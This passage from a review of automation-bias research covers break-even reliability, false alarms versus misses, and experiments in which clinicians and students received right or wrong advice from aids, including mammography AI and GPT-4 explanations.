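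An aid's silence can still do harm, especially when the user doesn't know there is a fault to diagnose. A user who loses only the aid's recommendations can still attempt the diagnosis unaided, but without an alarm may not realize that one is needed. In Bahner's experiment, when the aid missed a fault, no alarm sounded either. Among students who had never seen the aid miss a fault, 80% failed to respond to the first missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state. That is at least as bad as the 74% who followed the wrong diagnosis.

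### The effort of checking

If people weigh the effort of a check against its likely benefit, they should check less when checking is harder. Manzey's first experiment can test this directly, because operators had to do more to confirm some faults than others.

| Steps needed to confirm the diagnosis | Share of steps that aided students completed |
|---|---|
| Two readings | 97.6% |
| Three or four readings | 93.1% |
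| Two readings and two adjustments to the system | 91.1% |

The decline was modest overall and concentrated in one kind of fault. All three aided groups checked the two simpler kinds equally thoroughly, but on the most complex kind, the students whose aid carried out the repairs completed fewer steps than the others. Most of them opened the readings but skipped the adjustments they needed to tell two possible faults apart. The aid had made all the adjustments for them during repairs, and the researchers suspect that the habit of not adjusting anything spread to their checks. Although all three groups received the same diagnoses, these students also accepted them sooner, after 21 seconds on average instead of 28.

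An earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, which Manzey and colleagues describe, seems to contradict this. With essentially the same task, people whose aid acted by itself spent more time checking than people who had to carry out the repair themselves. But that aid always waited for a fixed interval to let the operator veto its plan, so checking during the interval did not delay the repair. In Manzey's version, the repair began as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis, and every extra click delayed it. Both results are what we would expect if people check less when checking delays the repair, although Manzey's team also warns that strong practice effects make the earlier experiment hard to interpret.

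Neither experiment shows how much the effort of checking changes the number of commission errors. Each of Manzey's students saw only one wrong diagnosis, so there was no way to compare errors on faults that were easy to verify with errors on faults that were hard to verify. The students also knew they were being studied and had just been warned to check when the drop from 97.6% to 91.1% occurred. People who have used an aid for years, and whose checks take minutes instead of seconds, might reduce their checking far more.

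Effort does not fully explain whether people check an aid's recommendations. The Berlin group also ran the simulation between 4 and 8 in the morning with students who had been awake for more than 20 hours. Checking should have felt harder to them, yet they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in daytime sessions. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, seven of 16 students followed it during the day and one of 16 at night. The tired students seem to have known they were at risk of making mistakes and taken more care to compensate. They reported more effort, and their responses to the icon slowed as the night went on.

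## Pooled results on how reliable an aid must be

Skitka's flight task and the first of Manzey's experiments both gave a break-even reliability of 80%, and the icing simulator gave 83%. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed many experiments to find a typical value.

Someone who used an aid perfectly would never do worse with it than without it, because they could ignore it. If people do worse, they must be following the aid too readily or losing time and attention to it. A break-even figure therefore reflects how people use the aid as well as how good it is, so training or a better display might change it.

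### The 70% estimate and its reanalysis

Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between an aided condition and an unaided baseline. According to Rein and colleagues, a comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no statistically significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 because the experiment had tested several levels of reliability and also found significant differences between those levels. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%, and below 70% an aid was more likely to lower performance than to raise it.

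Some comparisons measured "performance" by response times rather than errors, and others by how well people did a second task that the aid did not help with. The experiments had to let participants see the aid fail in training, or at least tell them that it could, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to someone who believes an aid is infallible.

The number of studies behind the estimate is slightly uncertain. Rein and colleagues report 16, but they dropped eight studies from the original set and kept nine, which makes 17.

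Rein's team dropped four of those eight because they lacked a sufficiently comparable unaided condition. The 1993 three-task experiment on complacency was one of these four. Another three compared the baseline only with an average over several aids of different reliability, and the last reported too little detail. After adding three studies, the team had 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

They also replaced the scores with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. This avoids a weakness of the original scoring, in which a substantial benefit could count as zero if the experiment had few participants. The line that fitted the new data best was

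d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which gives a break-even reliability of 65%. It predicts a moderate loss (−0.37) with an aid that is right 60% of the time, and a large gain (1.05) with one that is right 80% of the time.

The 95% interval for the break-even point ran from 39% to 72%. This is probably too narrow, because Rein and colleagues resampled the 34 comparisons as if they were independent, although many came from the same experiment and some from the same participants. Differences in reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in the effects.

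The data are rough. For Skitka's flight task, for example, Rein's team estimated an effect of zero from incomplete figures in the journal article, but in the NASA report on the same experiment, the aided students made five fewer errors per 100 events. The team checked that its estimated values made no meaningful difference to the overall results.

### Why 70% is a weak design rule

Only two of the 12 studies in the reanalysis found that an aid made performance worse. The same research group ran both, with similar flight tasks. Without those two studies, the reanalysis would have had no break-even point to estimate, because every remaining effect was zero or positive. The largest losses came from a single experiment with about eight students in each group.

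Overall reliability also conceals what an aid gets wrong. These aids from the reanalysis had the same reliability in pairs, but they behaved very differently:

| Task | Reliability | Events announced | False-alarm rate | Effect of the aid (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detection | 95% | 40% | 3% | 0.43 and 0.50 |
| Visual search | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5.78 and 6.46 |
| Simulated flight | 60% | 100% | 80% | −2.23 and −2.37 |
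| Simulated flight | 60% | 20% | 0% | −1.01 and 0.37 |

The aid in the top row missed more than half of all events and still had a reliability of 95%, because events were rare. In the boiler-room log, only 50 of 1,000 intervals contained an event, so an aid that never reported one would also have a reliability of 95%, well above a 70% threshold.

For the same reason, Rein and colleagues could not determine whether Conflict Probe, the aircraft conflict software, was reliable enough. Its best reliability on traffic from the Washington control centre was 96% if every correct silence counted and 19% if none did. The break-even figure also depends on how correct silences are counted, since some of the pooled experiments reported none and in others they made up as much as 95% of cases. Rein's team also tried hit rate, false-alarm rate and the share of alerts that were true as predictors, but found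 no stable relationship between any of them and the aid's benefit.

Most participants were novices, who have more to gain from an aid than experts do. Rein and colleagues suggest that even an aid that is 80% or 90% reliable might worsen an experienced air traffic controller's performance. The only study in the pool that tested certified controllers found almost no effect from an aid that was right 67% of the time (0.07) and a moderate gain at 75% (0.49).

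Other experiments agree only loosely with a figure around 70%. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with a reliability of 85% or 96% improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, while one at 60% did not. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* reports a Berlin experiment with alarms whose errors were missed events. People with these alarms outperformed people without them at every reliability tested, from 93.75% to 68.75%. At 68.75%, however, they had to put more effort into dividing their attention and did relatively worse on another task.

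The pooled figure is useful as a warning that an aid can be bad enough to do harm even when people know its faults. To find out whether a particular aid is good enough, a designer still needs to test it with its intended users, with events occurring about as often as they do in real use.

### Whether more automation does more harm when it fails

A designer can change how much an aid does as well as how reliable it is. In the boiler room, a computer could draw attention to a gauge, diagnose the fault, name the valve to open, or open the valve itself. Onnasch and colleagues call this the degree of automation, and in 2014 they pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees. They expected a trade-off, which they named after the lumberjack's observation about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

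Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving tied ranks where differences were not statistically significant. They correlated the ranks for degree of automation with the ranks for performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance improved with the degree of automation while the automation worked (an average correlation of 0.51), but worsened with it when the automation failed (−0.34). The result for failures comes from nine studies, five of which showed the decline.

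In this analysis, "failure" mostly means a complete breakdown of the automation, not a wrong recommendation. People had to take over the task by hand and presumably knew that the automation had failed. Onnasch and colleagues counted omission and commission errors under situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, along with questionnaires and quizzes about the state of the system. Situation awareness declined overall as automation increased (−0.29), but only five of the 11 studies found a decline. Four found no effect and two found an improvement. The pooled evidence that more automation leads people to follow more wrong advice is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

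The same caution applies to the finding that harm is most likely once an aid selects actions as well as analysing information. Among the six studies that covered both kinds of aid, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But this figure appears to come from only two experiments, both by the Berlin group, because the other four studies did not measure performance after a breakdown. The icing experiment independently supports the finding, since wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information.

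### Trusting silence and obeying alerts

An aid that is wrong 40% of the time can give many false alarms, miss many events, or do some of each. Designers control the balance when they set the aid's threshold, so they need to know which kind of error affects people more.

The usual theory starts from Meyer's distinction between reliance, which is assuming all is well when the aid is silent, and compliance, which is acting on its alerts. If the boiler-room computer often gives false alarms, the attendant has reason to doubt each new alert. The attendant may finish another job before looking, or check the gauge before opening the valve, and so respond more slowly even to true alerts. In the worst case, the attendant ignores the alerts, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If the computer instead misses many events, the attendant should still respond quickly to alerts but can't assume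 all is well without one. The attendant then has to keep scanning the gauges, which leaves less attention for other work. The theory predicts that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

Pooled data show that people follow an aid without checking more often when it is more reliable. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (Schuler and Yang, 2022) analysed eight research records on people who followed an aid without checking the raw data while doing two tasks at once. On average, they obeyed 45% of alerts and trusted 64% of silences without checking. The share of alerts obeyed unchecked rose by about 8 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of alerts that were true, and the share of silences trusted unchecked rose by about 9 points for every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct.

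*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) extended the analysis to how often people checked. A 10-point drop in the share of correct silences went with about 9 points more checking during silence, while the same drop in the share of true alerts went with about 5 points more checking after alerts. The difference was not quite statistically significant. Neither analysis measured errors, so neither gives a new break-even figure.

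### Whether false alarms do more damage than misses

The main evidence for an asymmetry comes from *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), an earlier report of the experiment that produced the largest losses in Rein's reanalysis. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's reading, compare it with a target value that changed every 30 seconds, and press a key if the reading was outside the permitted range, which happened on half of the trials.

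One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but announced only eight of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
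|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time, all trials | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response time, announced failures | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower and less accurate than students with no aid, while those with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from the unaided group in speed or accuracy. Students responded to the miss-prone aid's rare alerts as fast as they did to the perfect aid's, so misses had not reduced compliance.

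False alarms seemed to reduce reliance as well as compliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet their tracking before any alert or failure was much worse than that of students with a perfect aid, which suggests they were looking at the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues note that Wickens and colleagues' eye-tracking study of drone pilots had also found that false alarms drew people's gaze to the raw data. Tracking was worst in the false-alarm group, but the difference from the miss-prone group was not statistically significant.

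Students in the experiment acted on 35% of the false alarms. Without an aid, students who were as accurate as the baseline group and had no bias towards or against responding would respond wrongly to only about 7% of trials without a failure, so the alerts probably caused most of these commission errors. Students with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it didn't announce. The figure was 41% in Skitka's flight task, but that aid missed only 6% of events. This one missed 80%, which gave students little reason to depend on it.

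Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons why false alarms did more damage. The false-alarm-prone aid interrupted students on 72 of the 80 trials, compared with eight for the miss-prone aid. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, and may make people think less of the aid in general. Finally, students may have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge an alert quickly when it came. This last reason seems quite likely, because an alert came on nine trials out of ten. If so, students may have looked early because they had good reason to expect an interruption, and not necessarily because they distrusted the aid's silence.

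Other experiments found the opposite or no clear difference. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible conflicts. In two experiments, the alert had an overall reliability of 75%. It produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms in one, and four false alarms for every miss in the other. The extra false alarms made pilots slower to respond to alerts, but the pilots judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

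The task may explain why the result differed from Dixon and colleagues' result. As two aircraft get closer, it becomes easier to tell whether they will conflict, so a pilot who delays can make a better decision. Delay had no such advantage with the gauge. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers can justify extra false alarms because misses appear harmful. However, they compared different pilots in separate experiments, and the alternative was a balanced aid, not one that mostly missed events.

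Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to reproduce the asymmetry in simulated baggage screening. Participants reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, but speed and accuracy showed no general difference. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis that includes this experiment, gives the aid's reliability as 95%. Such an aid rarely makes either kind of error, so any asymmetry would be harder to detect than with the 60%-reliable aids in the gauge experiment.

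False alarms may simply be more noticeable than misses, so Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two equally conspicuous in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, an experiment in which 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Trust then fell by a similar amount with either kind of error. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

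This supports the idea that false alarms damage trust more in some settings because people notice them more. It doesn't rule out a remaining difference in performance, and Bartlett and McCarley note that some earlier studies found stronger disuse of false-alarm-prone aids even when the two kinds of error were perceptually matched. Good evidence shows that the two kinds of error change behaviour in different ways, but it doesn't establish that false alarms are generally worse.

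### How much of the possible benefit people obtain

An aid can be well above its break-even reliability and still help people far less than it could. Bartlett and McCarley measured this shortfall by comparing people's results in their 2017 experiments with the ideal combination of person and aid. Participants decided whether orange or blue dots were more common in images with a 52 to 48 split, which made the task difficult but not impossible. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that gave its own answer first. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after each image whether they had answered correctly.

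In the first and third experiments, the aid gave its answer and a number for the strength of its evidence. In the second, it gave only its answer. Participants in the third experiment also earned points for accuracy. The possible gain in the table is how much the aid's information would increase an ideal user's sensitivity.

| Experiment | What the aid provided | Actual gain in d′ | Possible gain in d′ | Share obtained |
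|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Answer and strength of evidence | 0.48 | 1.54 | 31% |
| Second | Answer only | 0.55 | 1.20 | 46% |
| Third | Answer and strength of evidence, with points for accuracy | 0.58 | 1.55 | 37% |

People therefore got between about a third and a half of the possible improvement. In the first experiment, they were wrong on about 16% of images when working alone and 10% with the aid. An ideal user would have been wrong on 3% or 4%. People would have done better to copy the aid's answer every time, which would have made them wrong on 7%.

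The numbers for strength of evidence made no detectable difference. Participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but the researchers didn't tell them how much more likely, and 100 images may have been too few for them to learn it. Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation, since awarding points for accuracy did little to improve the result.

Participants gave the aid too little weight. They correctly needed less evidence to answer "orange" when the aid's answer was "orange" than when it was "blue", but the difference between the two thresholds was only about half an ideal user's. Their overall accuracy was close to what they would have achieved by copying the aid's answer on a random 93% of images and deciding alone on the rest, although their thresholds did not fit that strategy either.

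This is the opposite of what happened in the flight and space-capsule experiments, where many people followed aids that were plainly wrong. The difference may depend on whether people form their own impression. Participants in the dot experiments had to look at every image, and may have trusted what they saw too much. A student flying a simulator who hadn't looked at the gauge had no impression to compare with the computer's report. The same person could therefore rely too little on an aid in cases they examine and too much in cases they don't, and an average across both kinds of case would hide both problems.

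People also seem to waste more of an aid's help as the aid improves. In their 2020 experiment, Bartlett and McCarley found that people used the 60% aid almost ideally and the most reliable aids very inefficiently. This is partly because a poor aid has little to offer. If half the cases contain a signal and the aid favors neither answer, a person with a sensitivity of 2 can reach at most 2.06 with an aid that is right 60% of the time and 4.03 with one that is right 96% of the time. Someone who gives every aid too little weight therefore loses far more with the 96% aid than with the 60% aid, where there is almost nothing to lose.

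In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty in an experiment with 127 participants. People fell short of ideal performance in every condition. They fell furthest short with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, when they most needed to depend on the aid. The researchers attribute the shortfall to people not increasing their dependence enough as the aid gets better or the task gets harder.

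The dot task is artificial, but *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people also used an aid suboptimally in a security-screening task. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person did with an aid. People therefore don't seem to be generally bad at using a second opinion, though they may find it harder to judge how much weight to give an aid's output.

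## Clinicians and reviewers given wrong output

Most participants in the experiments so far were students who had only just learned the task. Clinicians have years of practice with their raw data, which ought to help them catch an aid's mistakes, but that data is often more ambiguous than a gauge reading.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Some early medical evidence comes from Britain, where Alberdi and colleagues studied expert readers using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Earlier studies had found that such software either helped or made no difference on average. Alberdi's group also looked at how readers responded when the software was wrong, including when it failed to mark a cancer. With the software, some readers made fewer errors on some cases, while other readers made more.

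The added errors could occur even among readers who reported mistrusting the software, so complacency did not explain them. One possible cause was that readers used the marks for a purpose the designers had ruled out. The marks were only supposed to draw attention to an area. A reader who had already decided to recall a woman for further tests was not supposed to reverse that decision because the software had marked nothing. Readers who did so had found the suspicious feature themselves, then dismissed it because it was unmarked.

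The AuntMinnie news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more direct test, which Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system while a camera tracked their eyes. The 60 cases included 14 cancers the AI missed and 14 healthy women for whom it displayed a warning. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment and gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

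Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% without AI and 39% with it. The share overlooked therefore roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%.

Readers' eye movements on these cases changed little with AI. They made 0.44 fixations a second with it and 0.47 without it, and their fixations were about 4% shorter with it. This small difference seems unlikely to explain the large change in detection. The readers may have seen the same features but required stronger evidence before recalling the woman, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested. However, they could also have failed to look at the small area that mattered without changing these averages much.

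Among healthy women for whom the AI gave a false alarm, readers surprisingly made fewer wrong recalls with AI (61%) than without it (79%). One possible reason is that the system displayed every region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and readers took the low scores as reassurance. In one healthy woman's images, it displayed three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six without AI to two with it.

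Another possible explanation is that readers recalled fewer women overall in the second round. That would reduce false recalls and increase missed cancers, even if the AI's failure to flag a particular cancer had no effect. Every reader worked without AI first, and no group read the images twice without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second session.

The experiment also doesn't show that AI makes mammogram reading worse overall, since the system missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test set. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports a similar comparison on 150 mammograms, half with cancer, in which radiologists distinguished the two groups better with AI than without.

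### Wrong suggestions compared with right ones

In the best-known experiment on AI and mammograms, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The experiment included no readings without suggestions.

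| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-percentage-point difference for the inexperienced radiologists is the sum of what they gained from right advice and what they lost from wrong advice. If they would have rated 60% of cases correctly without the aid, right advice added 20 points and wrong advice took away 40, which gives a break-even reliability of 67%. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the gain was 40 points and the loss 20, and the break-even reliability would be 33%.

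The inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of all 40 mammograms correctly. The experiment didn't measure how well they would have done without the suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped them. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the other 28.

A later experiment controlled for case difficulty by pairing every case with both right and wrong advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and each resident saw either a right or a wrong estimate at random. Residents early in their training recommended the correct next step in 77% of cases with a right estimate and 45% with a wrong one. Advanced residents did so in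 91% and 89%. This experiment had no unaided group either, but if the right estimates didn't make advanced residents less accurate, the wrong ones lowered their accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

The materials probably helped them resist the wrong estimates. The reports described the findings in words, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a resident who knew what the findings meant could see that the number didn't fit. On a five-point scale, advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1, while early-stage residents gave them 3. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study also had to interpret the images, and wrong suggestions still strongly affected their ratings.

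In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The next table covers the scans on which the AI gave a false alarm and shows how often readers rated them as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
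| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false alarms therefore had a large effect on the inexperienced readers and no visible effect on the most experienced. However, a rating above "unremarkable" indicates only some degree of suspicion, and each row covers very few readers.

Experience seems to help people reject an aid's wrong suggestions, but the evidence that it helps when the aid misses something is weaker. The Nottingham readers were very experienced and still missed many more of the unmarked cancers. In the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, more experienced airline pilots were more prone to omission errors. This may be because an expert has no specific claim to reject when the aid flags nothing, but no experiment here compared the two kinds of mistake in experts and novices on the same cases.

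### Prescribing with correct, wrong and no alerts

An Australian experiment on prescribing tested all three conditions. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, recruited 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student read nine short patient histories and entered a list of medicines for each patient into a simulated prescribing system. Every list included one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient.

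The system gave no alerts for three of the patients, and the students knew it. For another three, it gave a correct alert about the unsafe medicine. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the unsafe medicine and a false alarm about a safe one. The students could check a standard drug reference within the system. The researchers told them that the alerts were sometimes wrong and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

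| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to deal with the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The first row shows omission errors and the second shows commission errors, each with an unaided baseline. False alarms must have caused almost all the commission errors, since students seldom left out the same kind of medicine without one. But students without alerts missed about half of the unsafe medicines, so most of the omission errors counted in the 77.8% would have occurred without the aid.

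Lyell and colleagues report that omission errors increased by 28.7%, meaning 28.7 percentage points, which is a 58% increase relative to the baseline. Figures from different studies can be compared directly only if they use the same kind of percentage.

When only errors with unsafe medicines are counted, correct alerts prevented 40.8 errors per 100 patients and missed alerts added 28.7, so the system would break even by flagging just 41% of the unsafe medicines. When both kinds of error count equally, students made 0.56 errors per patient without the alert system, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong ones. The break-even reliability rises to 67% because false alarms caused so many errors.

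The system in the experiment was right for only half of the patients, well below that level, and students made more of these errors with it than without it. But they had heard that its alerts were highly accurate, and any who believed this had good reason to rely on them, though not to ignore the instruction to check every alert.

The harm done by the missing alerts alone is also difficult to judge, because whenever the system missed an unsafe medicine, it gave a false alarm about another medicine on the same list. A student who had just dealt with that alert may have felt that the list had already been checked for safety. Without the false alarms, students might have made fewer omission errors.

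These students had nothing to do except prescribe, so people can make such errors even when they have only one task. For some patients, the researchers interrupted the student with a dose calculation, and for others they lengthened the list of medicines from three to eight. Neither change made a detectable difference to automation bias. Lyell and colleagues point out that even without alerts, students missed hardly more errors with the long lists than with the short ones, so the long lists may not have been hard enough to test the effect of difficulty.

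Students could identify the false alarms by checking the drug reference. Those who overrode them often said the reference listed no such problem. However, students also overrode some correct alerts, for instance because the patient already took the medicine regularly.

### Experts who commit to a judgement first

In many newer studies, people give their own answer before seeing the aid's. Researchers can then count how often a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Medical writers call such a change a negative consultation. Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Goddard and others, in which wrong advice led general practitioners to replace correct prescribing decisions with incorrect ones. The doctors were less accurate on harder cases before they saw any advice, but they were no more likely to follow wrong advice on those cases.

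*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 6% to 11% for negative consultations across several medical fields, and a pooled estimate that wrong output from a clinical aid increases the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26%. The paper credits the pooled estimate to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but it appears to come from a 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt.

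The 26% is a relative increase. If clinicians working alone get 40% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 50%, and if they get 10% wrong, to about 13%. But a single figure can't describe the field well. In Lyell's experiment, wrong output increased omission errors by 58% and made commission errors almost nine times as common.

In the largest recent collection of results, however, clinicians ignored good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined experiments in six diagnostic settings with over 300 medical professionals, who judged knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI whose accuracy was usually about 80%, and then gave a final diagnosis.

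When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 28% of the time, ranging from 13% for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays. By a rough calculation from the published odds, they gave up a correct diagnosis after wrong advice about one time in six, but kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice about two times in three. Because the AI was right far more often than wrong, participants missed more correct diagnoses by rejecting its advice than by following it.

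On average, the advice still improved accuracy, by 3.5 percentage points in the detailed results and 2 in the abstract. Accuracy also rose in two settings where the AI was less accurate than the average participant, which can happen when the AI and the participants make mistakes on different cases.

Cabitza and colleagues also propose a measure called appropriate reliance, which came to 28%. If a participant and the AI were both right from the start, the measure counts the case only if the participant then became more confident, so the other 72% can include cases that participants handled well.

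Rosbach and colleagues studied a task in which the answer is a number. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated it again with a prediction from a working AI system, whose mistakes were its own rather than ones the researchers had planted. A standard measure of influence is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

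If an expert first says 20%, the AI gives 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the expert has given the AI's prediction a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all the estimates, the experts gave their own earlier judgement a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. In theory, nearly equal weights are sensible for two equally accurate sources, so this result doesn't by itself indicate a bias. Average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

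Some genetic tests depend on whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells. The expert in the example, who moved from 20% to 30%, would have crossed that threshold just by averaging their own estimate with the AI's. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but slightly more switches across the threshold were harmful than helpful. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side ended up on the wrong side with the AI, while in 29, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

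The 7% is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong, and this error could not occur in either. If, say, 140 combined a correct first estimate with wrong advice, the experts would have followed the advice in 27% of the cases where it could cause this error. Second, the experts gave their first estimates two weeks earlier, and someone who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 26% on another, with or without AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many of the 38 changes came from ordinary inconsistency.

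Time pressure did not change the number of these errors, which was 19 both with and without the countdown, but it increased the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. The overturned estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, though there were too few cases to establish a difference reliably.

### Advice from language models

When a language model explains its diagnosis, the explanation might help a doctor find a mistake, or it might make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), with 101 US radiologists and 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in one of three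 formats. They did not correct the model's mistakes.

| Format | Model's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy against no advice | How often radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

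The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would produce.

Radiologists agreed with wrong answers most often when the model gave a ranked list, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. The model's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those seven the correct diagnosis appeared lower on the list. Perhaps radiologists took the first diagnosis as the answer and paid less attention to the alternatives.

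Spitzer and colleagues counted any match with the model's wrong answer as following it, even if the radiologist would have reached that answer alone, so these percentages do not measure how often the model caused an error. The model was wrong in between four and seven cases, depending on the format, so one unusually convincing mistake could change a percentage considerably.

The radiologists who saw the reasoning also received better advice, because the model was right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases the model got consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this analysis drops the cases in which the format made the most difference. Still, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from seeing the reasoning rather than from the model's better diagnoses.

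Other trials of language models have had mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access lost far more accuracy by not using the model's answers than they could have lost by trusting it too much. In another trial in the review, wrong advice from a model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from reliance on AI preliminary because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

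### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Experiments outside medicine also ask people to judge before they see advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the five easier rounds, the features needed for a correct answer were visible.

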